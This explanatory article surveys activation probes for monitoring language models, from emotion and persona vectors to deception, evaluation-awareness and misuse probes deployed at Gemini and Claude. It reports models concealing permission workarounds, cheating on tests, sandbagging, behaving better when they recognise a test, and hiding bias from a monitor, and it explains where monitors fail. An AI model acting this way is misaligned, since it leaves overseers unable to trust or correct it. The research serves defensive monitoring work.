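Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where a "perfectionist" vector made the model more cautious, as the paranoia vector did. Perfectionism is a personality trait rather than an emotion, so the shared effect may come from putting the model in a situation that calls for care. I think this is a good point.

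Another example is less convincing. When the model faced a proof it could not complete, the "desperate" reading rose during its honest attempts and fell once it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris regards positive emotion at a wrong answer as an anomaly for the view that these are functional emotions, but people also feel relieved when they think they have found a way out, even a bad one.

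*Breaking Bad* provides evidence for both views. Its direction comes from stories that avoid emotional words, and it promotes words about attempts and inability, while the desperation vector promotes words such as "despair" and "panic". Subtracting the *Breaking Bad* direction reduced cheating in Qwen more than subtracting the desperation vector did, which favours the situational view. However, when the paper splits its direction into components, the one it calls "mood" has the strongest individual effect.

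The two views make different predictions about concealment. The Mythos Preview card describes a case where the model worked around its permissions with code that erased itself, and another where it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic analysed these cases with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many narrower features, and found active features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. According to Peiris, the card doesn't report emotion readings for the same cases.

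A model that calmly hides what it has done may have plenty of options and no reason to be desperate. If the emotion readings stay flat in these cases while the concealment features are active, an emotion monitor would miss some of the behaviour that developers most want to catch. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on these transcripts to find out, and measuring the angles between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. The card reports such a measurement for one other feature, "unsafe and risky code". The closest of the 171 emotion vectors had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.13, so even the best match captured very little of the feature.

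## Which other internal states have been proposed for monitoring?

An emotion monitor could miss a model that calmly hides what it has done, and could raise a false alarm when someone in a story is frightened. Researchers have found other directions that might reduce one of these errors. These concern the model's character, deception, whether the model recognises that it is being tested, how much is at stake in a conversation and, in robots, how far a task has progressed.

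### Character drift

Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 to track traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The method needs only a trait's name and a short description. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts (standing instructions before the conversation). One prompt in each pair brings out the trait and the other suppresses it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of replies.

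A monitor can read this vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies, to predict how strongly the trait will show in the reply. Like an emotion reading taken before the reply, this reading can identify prompts that tend to bring out flattery, but not which replies will contain it.

Persona vectors can also be used to detect changes in the model itself. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how they predicted personality shifts after fine-tuning (further training) on narrow data. For instance, training a model to write insecure code pushed it along the "evil" direction, apparently because this was more efficient than learning only the one bad habit. A developer could check for such shifts after each update without running a live monitor.

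Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for any departure from a model's normal character, without naming the trait in advance. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. The models also answered the same questions as themselves. The axis is:

a = m(default Assistant) − m(all fully played roles)

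Here m is an average activation over the replies. A high reading means the model is close to its usual Assistant character. The researchers found a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer, when they computed the main way the roles differ from one another.

The researchers tracked how the reading changed during conversations in which other language models played the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one case study, the reading fell slowly as Llama talked with a simulated user in distress. When the user said they wanted to leave the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea.

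Drift does not always lead to harm. In another experiment, the models took on a role, answered an unrelated question, and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. One reason is that the axis measures how far the model is from the Assistant, but not which character it has adopted. The angel and demon roles are about equally far away, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

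Activations near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, so a high reading is fairly reassuring about this kind of request. It may not be reassuring about other kinds of harm, because a model that cheats on tests in a composed, professional tone, as Sonnet 4.5 did, might stay close to the Assistant end throughout.

The reading also depends heavily on the user's latest message. The message's content predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but barely predicted the change from the previous reply. Emotional disclosures lower the reading, and so do requests for a particular authorial voice, so novelists would probably cause many false alarms.

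Still, when an emotion vector gives a high "desperate" reading, the model's position on the axis might help show whether it is speaking as the Assistant or playing a character. Using the two together would need testing.

Lu and colleagues suggest using the axis as a real-time measure in deployment, but only as future work. They did test an intervention that reads it at every token. With the axis scaled to length one, "activation capping" changes the activations h as follows:

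h ← h − a · min(h · a − τ, 0)

When the reading h · a falls below the floor τ, the formula adds just enough of the axis to bring it back up to τ. Unlike constant steering towards "calm", capping changes nothing while the reading is above the floor. The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of readings in their role-play data and applied it across a band of layers. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60%, without reducing performance on four benchmarks.

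### Deception

Deception probes have been tested more than the other candidates, and the results give reason for caution about all of them. Much of the later work builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). Its training data contains no real deception. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same factual statement follows in both cases. The probe, a simple classifier, learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The last five tokens of each statement are left out, so its input includes "The blue whale is the..." but not the end of the sentence. This should make it learn the intention to deceive instead of whether the statement is true.

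In early tests, such as one on concealing insider trading, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96. On a role-play dataset, it caught 73.2% of deceptive replies with a threshold that only 1% of harmless replies exceeded. The figure first reported was 96%, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, which they describe in *Did you lie?*. The code used the 99th percentile of scores for individual tokens from all the harmless replies, whereas the monitor scores a reply by its average over tokens.

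The probe also works much better on some kinds of deception than on others. Natarajan and colleagues tested the original recipe on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B and found an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game with an explicit instruction to lie, but 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. A score of 0.374 is worse than chance, which means the honest replies in that part of MASK tended to score as more deceptive than the lies.

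The researchers then tried other pairs of instructions, many of them aimed at a specific kind of deception such as bluffing or concealment. The best all-round probe raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they used the test results to choose the probes. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations do contain information that separates the lies from the honest replies in each dataset, but it is difficult to get a probe to learn something that also holds in other datasets.

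Most of these tests use a prompt to make the model lie. A model that learned to lie in training would be more worrying, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to keep secrets. Some, for instance, use their belief that the user is a woman when they translate a sentence into French, but deny having that belief when the user asks. On prompted lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.85. On the trained models this fell to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A second probe, which reads the activations at the answer to a follow-up question, "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

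The threshold seems to explain part of the collapse. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it ranked many lies above honest replies. But the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary requests, and it no longer separated the two groups, so an alarm based on the scores would have been almost useless.

The type of secret also mattered. When an ordinary model received the gender secret in a prompt, without any special training, the Goldowsky-Dill probe again scored 0.5, while the follow-up question scored 0.85. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which builds on an earlier benchmark of lies, notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. Yet reading activations ought to help most in those cases.

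von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what eight earlier probes might be detecting instead. They had models play people with false beliefs, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. When the true answers came from the normal Assistant and the false ones from the characters, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.862 on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers placed both answers after the same role-play instruction, it fell to 0.438. Much of the earlier success had apparently come from the instruction, not the answer.

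Another of their tests requires the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it. On this kind of test, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC was 0.17, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest than the true one. Almost all the earlier probes did the same. A monitor with this fault might flag a model that refuses an improper instruction and fail to flag one that lies because its operator told it to.

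Better training data can fix some of these faults. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instruction demands a wrong answer, and their own probe scored 0.976 on the shared role-play test and 1.0 on the brackets. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) raised AUROCs on unfamiliar writing styles to about 0.98 by varying the style of the training text.

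Both remedies address problems that the researchers had already identified. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confounders but scored 0.171 on the shared role-play test, so something other than those confounders must be causing its errors. All this work also used prepared datasets, and live conversations are likely to contain more conditions that the researchers did not anticipate.

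### Why deception is hard to label

Researchers need reliably labeled examples to train or test a deception probe. False statements are fairly easy to label, because researchers can compare them with the correct answer and check that the model gives that answer when it has no reason to lie. Intent to deceive is much harder to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and wants, which a transcript doesn't show directly.

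Deception is hard to identify because a model can mislead someone without representing what that person believes. A stick insect, for example, deceives predators through its shape alone, and a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog. To find out, experimenters would have to vary what the target believes and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

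Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned this to get past the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely but say that it would take further investigation to tell. The applicants are equally badly off either way, but an alarm for strategic deception should go off only if the model planned it.

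Role-play makes the labels even more uncertain, because a model in a story that calls for deceit may only be playing its role. Studies treat these cases differently, so the same statement can count as a lie in one study and not in another. von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's claims as lies, since they contradict what the normal Assistant says and could mislead users regardless of the reason. A probe that worked perfectly by this definition would flag every model that says something untrue while playing a character. Cooney and colleagues require the model to believe that its statement is false, and warn that a model in a role may sincerely adopt the character's belief.

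Checking what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so the test cases are biased towards lies that researchers can already detect in some way. Cooney and colleagues looked for the secret in the models' written reasoning, which favours lies that are visible there. Even labels based on facts can be wrong. When they had another model recheck part of the Liars' Bench dataset, its results contradicted 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers.

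### Awareness of being tested

Developers use test results to predict how a model will behave in deployment. The prediction fails if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. If A means that the model takes its situation to be a test, then in any setting:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) P(A) + P(harm | not A) P(not A)

Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 0.5% of runs. If it mistakes only 10% of real conversations for tests, the rate in deployment will be 4.5%, nine times higher. A probe for whether the model thinks it is being tested could reveal the gap, or let testers give more weight to the runs that the model took to be real. The final version of Sonnet 4.5 had this problem in the blackmail scenario.

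Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a probe in Llama 3.3 70B that distinguishes testing from deployment. They took the mean difference between activations in the two contexts for each of six training sets at each of the model's 80 layers, which gave 480 candidate directions. Some training examples were very simple. In one pair, both examples ask whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and they differ only in the answer, "(A)" for yes or "(B)" for no.

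On a benchmark of testing and deployment prompts, the best probe from each training set had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the layers, and the top probe was also trained on data from it. They preferred a probe that scored 0.816 and transferred better to other datasets. Test prompts tend to be longer, but a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, so the probe had also learned other differences.

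The researchers then ran the preferred probe on four datasets for studying deception. It classified as test-like 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) prompts, 81% of the role-play prompts and 37% of the AI Liar prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues evaluated their deception probe on the same four kinds of scenario. Good results on these scenarios may therefore show only that the deception probe detects deception in situations the model represents as staged.

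The awareness probe also makes mistakes. Test-like prompts often contain more formatting, and the probe scores some real users' maths questions as tests because they closely resemble benchmark problems. Steering along the directions also had little effect on behaviour. It restored less than 5% of the accuracy Llama lost by sandbagging, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt restored 83%.

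Nguyen and colleagues worked with stored prompts, and this reading may not need to be taken live. A developer could run the probe over test transcripts and a sample of real conversations, then compare the two distributions of scores. A real conversation that seems like a test is not a problem in itself, so there would be little reason to raise an alarm about it.

### High-stakes situations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to detect whether a bad answer in a conversation could do serious harm, rather than to detect the model's own state. In its training data, a complaint about dangerous negligence on a construction site counts as high-stakes, but a melodramatic argument about where to have dinner, in which everyone "starves and waits in agony", does not. An emotion vector might well give high readings for both.

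GPT-4o wrote the training examples and rated their stakes. The researchers trained several types of probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and chose one that learns how much weight to give each token, because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. They tested it on six other datasets, including medical records, mental-health material and tool use. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best monitor that used a separate language model. Adding as few as 32 examples from the target setting to the training data improved the probe significantly.

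Performance in deployment may be lower than these figures, because the researchers removed examples with middling or uncertain ratings from both the training and test data, and made half of each test set high-stakes. Live traffic would contain many unclear cases. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, although the researchers' own labels for a subset agreed with it closely.

A high reading does not indicate whether the model has behaved badly. The conversation about a planned overdose, which could set off a false alarm in a desperation monitor, would be a correct detection for a high-stakes monitor. McKenzie and colleagues propose using the probe as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute, and they simulated this arrangement on their test data.

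### Task progress in robots

The labelling problem is much smaller in robot control, because people can see whether the robot completed its task. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on the activations of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They used only successful runs, and labelled each moment with the share of the run still remaining:

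ζ = 1 − t / T

Here t is the time since the start and T is the length of the run, so the labels require only timing data. In a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the value expected at that point in an average successful run, and raises an alarm if the robot is too far behind. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.788 for detecting failures on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. The probe is suitable for live use because it uses activations that the model already computes for each movement.

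Developers could train a similar probe for a coding agent on successful runs and check its alarms against the results of the agent's tests. But outcomes such as test results are good labels only when the model can't fake them. The robot monitor is designed to ignore runs that are ahead of schedule. A coding agent that tampers with its tests would also seem to finish early, so a similar monitor might not flag it.

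### How they compare with emotion vectors

| Reading | Generality | Closeness to harm | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors | Broad, across many situations | Distant; often high during good behaviour | Clear in stories, unclear for the Assistant |
| Persona vectors | One trait per vector | Varies; flattery can be harmful in itself | Fairly clear from the replies |
| Assistant Axis | Any departure from normal character | Distant; many other characters are harmless | Clear for assigned roles, less so for gradual drift |
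| Deception probes | Narrow so far | Close | Fairly clear for falsehoods, poor for intent |
| Evaluation-awareness probes | Many kinds of test | Indirect; they help to interpret test results | Clear for where a prompt came from, unclear for how the model sees it |
| High-stakes probes | Many subjects | They measure what could go wrong, not misbehaviour | Good in clear cases |
| Task-progress probes | Tasks with a typical course | Close to failure, which may be harmless | Very good |

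Signals that cover the widest range of situations tend to be the least directly linked to harm. A high desperation reading, for example, is only a reason to investigate further. A reliable deception alarm would justify a stronger response, but current probes often fail on new kinds of deception.

Emotion vectors may look more general than deception probes partly because researchers have tested them less for flaws. Deception probes have been tested on dozens of models and many datasets, and researchers have checked whether they rely on shortcuts such as detecting obedience or role-play. Similar testing might expose similar problems in a desperation probe. For example, the probe could respond to deadlines or failed tests whether or not the model is about to misbehave.

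Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The "strong hope" is that the detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs. The "weak hope" is that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they detect something only correlated with lying. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak one plausible.

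Under the weak hope, researchers can label what a model did, such as tampering with tests or writing a false report, instead of what it meant to do. Harmful user requests are even easier to label, which may help explain why companies have designed their production probes to detect misuse.

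## Do deployed systems already read internal activations?

Some deployed systems already read internal activations, but they do so to catch misuse by users rather than to monitor the state of the model. Google DeepMind has added probes to public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has built a probe into the safeguards meant to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses probes to detect personal data in messages to its AI agents.

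An emotion monitor would look for something different but would face some of the same practical problems. A probe gives a reading at every token, so developers need a rule that turns thousands of readings into one decision. They also need somewhere to send the cases a probe can't settle.

### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

The most detailed public study of these problems is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested many probe designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they say their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't identify the deployed probe or give results from live traffic, so all their error rates come from prepared test sets.

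The probes use only the activations that Gemini computes while it processes a user's prompt. A high score means that the prompt resembles a request for help with an attack. The score doesn't indicate whether Gemini will comply, and it doesn't measure any tendency of Gemini's own. If Gemini sabotaged the code of a user who had made a harmless request, the probes wouldn't detect it. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's outputs to future work.

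Security experts labelled the short prompts in the study. Even with good labels, a probe's task is hard because many legitimate requests look like attacks. Someone who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a known software flaw may be a student or a defender. Requests to check code for vulnerabilities are also common and useful. The researchers call such cases "hard negatives".

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The probes read a single layer halfway through the model. For each design, the researchers trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

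The researchers then tested the probes on material that differed from the training data, as live traffic would. The hardest change was length. Training prompts for attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but a Gemini user can paste in several entire code repositories. The researchers built such prompts and placed a harmful request at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository. Their harmless comparison prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

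### Turning many token scores into one

Suppose that the probe gives token j a score s(j), and that the prompt has n tokens. The simplest rule takes the mean:

S = (1/n) Σ s(j)

Attention weighting lets some tokens count for more than others:

S = Σ a(j) s(j) / Σ a(j), where a(j) = exp(q · y(j))

Here y(j) stands for the activations at token j after a small neural network has transformed them, and q is a pattern that the probe learns in training. Tokens that resemble the pattern get more weight. Another rule uses only the highest score:

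S = max s(j)

The maximum of rolling means slides a short window along the text, takes a weighted mean inside it at each position, and keeps the highest result:

S = max over t of [Σ a(j) s(j) / Σ a(j)], with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

The probes that use attention, maxima or rolling means normally have ten "heads", each with its own learned patterns, and combine the heads' results.

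An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 100-token harmful request, and each of those 100 tokens scores 10 while every other token scores −1. The mean is about −0.999, almost the same as without the request. Now suppose attention weighting gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. If the same request were in a 10,000-token prompt, the weighted average would be about 9, which would set off an alarm. In the 900,000-token prompt it is about 0.1, because the harmless tokens together have 90% of the weight.

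The maximum is 10 whatever the length of the prompt. But a single harmless token with a stray score of 10 would give the same maximum, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain one. With an equally weighted rolling mean over ten tokens, one stray 10 among nine scores of −1 gives only 0.1, whereas ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 10, give 10.

The results for Kramár and colleagues' probes fit this account. The table also includes two language models that the researchers prompted to classify the same requests. The last column shows a weighted average over nine test sets, including short prompts and multi-turn conversations.

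| Method | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention weighting | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

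The researchers selected the rolling probe for further experiments. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts, even though they had trained it only on short ones. A probe that uses a maximum can do much worse than the one in the table. When they trained a probe with attention weighting and then switched it to a maximum for testing, it caught every attack in the long prompts but raised false alarms on 44% of the harmless prompts.

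In Kramár and colleagues' main results, attention weighting raises no false alarms on long prompts but misses most of the attacks, as we would expect if harmless tokens dilute the signal. In one passage, however, they write that it raises too many alarms on long prompts.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the linear probe. On a separate collection of academic datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while a logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear method, reached about 0.94. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Better training might lower the linear probe's overall error, but averaging over 900,000 tokens would still dilute a short request.

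An automated search supports the use of maximum values. The researchers started with a probe that used attention weighting and had it revised by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, AlphaEvolve produced a design that takes both the highest and the lowest values across the text. Its weighted error was 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's to say which is better.

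These findings also support using a moving average for emotion readings in long agent sessions. The best window may be longer than ten tokens, since an emotion usually affects a whole passage.

### Did a probe beat the language models?

To set each probe's threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted error on the validation data, and they used the same kind of measure to compare methods on the test data:

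weighted error = Σ w(i) e(i) / Σ w(i)

Here e(i) is the error rate on test set i. They give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives. Attacks are very rare, so even a low rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic would disrupt far more people than there are attackers. An occasional false alarm on a hard negative, such as a harmless question about hacking, is more acceptable.

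A monitor can therefore have a low weighted error and still have a high miss rate (the share of harmful cases that raise no alarm). The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks, but the probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash. The probe raised fewer false alarms on short hard negatives, at 6.7% compared with 14.1% for Flash.

Kramár and colleagues write at one point that a rolling probe that uses a maximum in place of the rolling means at test time "outperforms all LLMs", but in their main table it beats only the smallest of the three language models. The probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 3.71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro.

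The claim may be left over from an earlier draft, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. In the appendix results that use that weighting, the selected probe comes first among the methods discussed here, with 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But the version the claim refers to comes just behind Pro, at 0.95%. The researchers dropped this weighting because it led to extremely high miss rates, with the selected probe missing 39% of multi-turn attacks.

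The totals in the main table also don't match the stated weights. If we apply weights of 50, 5 and 2 to the nine error rates listed for each method, we get about 3.1% for Flash, 4.2% for both Pro and the selected probe, and 12.3% for the mean linear probe. The published totals match a weight of about 2 for missed attacks rather than the stated 5. Flash comes first either way, but its lead over the selected probe is larger with the stated weights.

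The study does support a more modest claim, also made in its introduction, that the best probes perform about as well as Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost. They are also clearly better than older designs. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their trained probes, the selected design beat the plain attention design in more than 99% of the samples and the linear designs in all of them. Determined attackers still get through all of these defences.

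### Letting a language model decide the unclear cases

A probe and a language model can also work together. In a cascade, the probe handles the clear cases and passes the rest to the language model. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request counts as harmless.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, the request counts as an attack.
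- If it falls between them, the language model decides.

Combining the selected probe with Flash gave the lowest error when about 8% of requests were sent to Flash, and this error was lower than either method's alone. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for what seems to be the same policy. The improvement depends on sending the right requests, since sending a random 8% to Flash would lower the weighted error only from 2.64% to about 2.59%.

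The method for choosing the thresholds helps to explain how a cascade can beat the stronger of its two parts. It starts with a policy that sends every request to the language model, then lets the probe take over from both ends of its scale. If the probe classifies the k lowest-scoring requests as harmless, the added error is:

L(k) = Σ [probe's error on request i − language model's error on request i]

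A second function, R(k), gives the added error when the probe classifies the k highest-scoring requests as attacks. The method moves requests to the probe from whichever end of the score range adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes the added error is negative, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong, so the best policy doesn't send every request to the language model.

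The size of the benefit is uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers chose the best points on the curve using test data, which tends to overstate the benefit. They think this is a minor problem because they varied only one quantity.

A cascade seems well suited to emotion readings, which are too ambiguous to justify action by themselves, but its second stage must be able to settle the question. A language model can judge a suspected cyberattack request because the evidence is in the request. If it were given a conversation with a high "desperate" reading and asked whether the monitored model was desperate, it might find nothing, as in the transcript where Sonnet 4.5 cheated while sounding composed. It would be better to have it look for misbehaviour, such as code that works only on the tests.

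### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons requests

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that read users' prompts and Claude's replies. Their training data came from a written "constitution" that described permitted and forbidden content. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues investigated whether reading Claude's own activations could serve the same purpose with less computation.

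They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the comparison. The researchers put this down to long prompts, in which dangerous content may be only a tiny part of the text. An exponential moving average worked better. At each token, it mixes the new score equally with the running average, and the monitor keeps the highest value:

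E(t) = 0.5 s(t) + 0.5 E(t − 1), and S = max E(t)

The three most recent tokens supply 87.5% of each average, so this works much like a short rolling window. Kramár and colleagues tried the same rule with their linear probe and found it far too sensitive. It missed 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A rule that works for one probe and subject therefore needs retesting for another.

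The 2025 work used only stored prompts, and nobody had tried to attack the probes directly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a probe into a system for real traffic. The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at every layer and keeps reading while the model writes its reply. This makes it closer to the proposed emotion monitor than the Gemini probes are, although its target is harmful content.

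Scoring a reply while it is being written complicates training, because each example has one label for the entire exchange but the probe has to score every token. For example, two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and one might later turn to weapons. Ordinary training would label the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe towards a score of 50% on harmless text.

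The researchers dealt with this in two steps. They first averaged the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single stray token could not flag a conversation. They then weighted the training loss at each token by how strongly the averaged score z(t) pointed to harm:

loss = Σ w(t) × error(t), where w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(k))

When the probe confidently rates the text as harmless, the weight is close to zero, so a low score on the shared opening brings almost no penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. On a set of about 7,000 stored attempts to get weapons information, using both steps gave the best results and using neither gave the worst. Probes that read every layer also did better than those that read only some, and about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against them. Kramár and colleagues, who read a single layer, list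 this as an option they didn't test.

Most developers of an emotion monitor would have a similar labelling problem. They could label a whole run as cheating or honest, but they usually couldn't say at which token the run began to go wrong. This training method might let a probe learn to find that token from whole-run labels.

### What happened on real traffic

The complete system is also a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and any that pass its threshold go to a separate classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 with further training for this task. The system then combines the two scores:

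final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Unlike the Gemini cascade, this cascade can't flag an exchange based on the probe's score alone, though a very high probe score still counts for more than half of the final result.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on production traffic for Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means a system scores real traffic but doesn't act on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%.

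In 100,000 exchanges, the probe would pass on about 5,500 and the system would flag about 50. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe passed on did not meet the final threshold. The first threshold was deliberately low to reduce the risk of missing something, but this meant that even a well-trained probe with a clear target depended on a second check. An emotion probe, with a less clear target, would probably need that check even more.

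The 0.05% refusal rate includes refusals of any real attempts to get weapons information, so it isn't exactly a false positive rate. But if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher. The first generation of classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38%. Two intermediate designs without a probe had rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly lower than the final system's, so the improvement didn't come only from the probe. The probe's main benefit was a large reduction in computation.

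The flag rate doesn't measure how much the system missed in real traffic, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues relied on people who tried to break it. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, these testers found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The researchers describe this as the best robustness of any system they evaluated, but the difference from their earlier cascade is small. At the earlier system's rate, the same number of attempts would yield about 1.7 serious weaknesses, which is hard to distinguish from one.

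The best evidence that activations add something comes from comparing and combining the scores of the probe and other classifiers. On the stored attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. The researchers used the test set to choose how to weight each pair, so the exact gains are a little optimistic. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

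The researchers present the cascade as the system that guards Sonnet 4.5, but their published rates come only from the month of shadow deployment. Fortune (2026) separately reported in February that, to counter cyberattacks, Anthropic was deploying probes that monitor Claude's internal activity as it generates responses and flag potential misuse in real time. The company was also expanding its ability to block traffic it identifies as malicious. The article gave no error rates.

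*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, describes a design that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now share, in which lightweight probes screen all traffic and language models that need more compute handle only the flagged cases. It is encouraging that both companies settled on this design, but their choices weren't fully independent, since Google DeepMind's researchers cite Anthropic's earlier probes and tested one of their scoring rules. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, but it describes the first as "a fast, topical classifier model" that checks whether content relates to biology, which doesn't suggest a probe on the activations of the model that answers.

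### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages before its AI agents processed them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the probes the two companies built to do this. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

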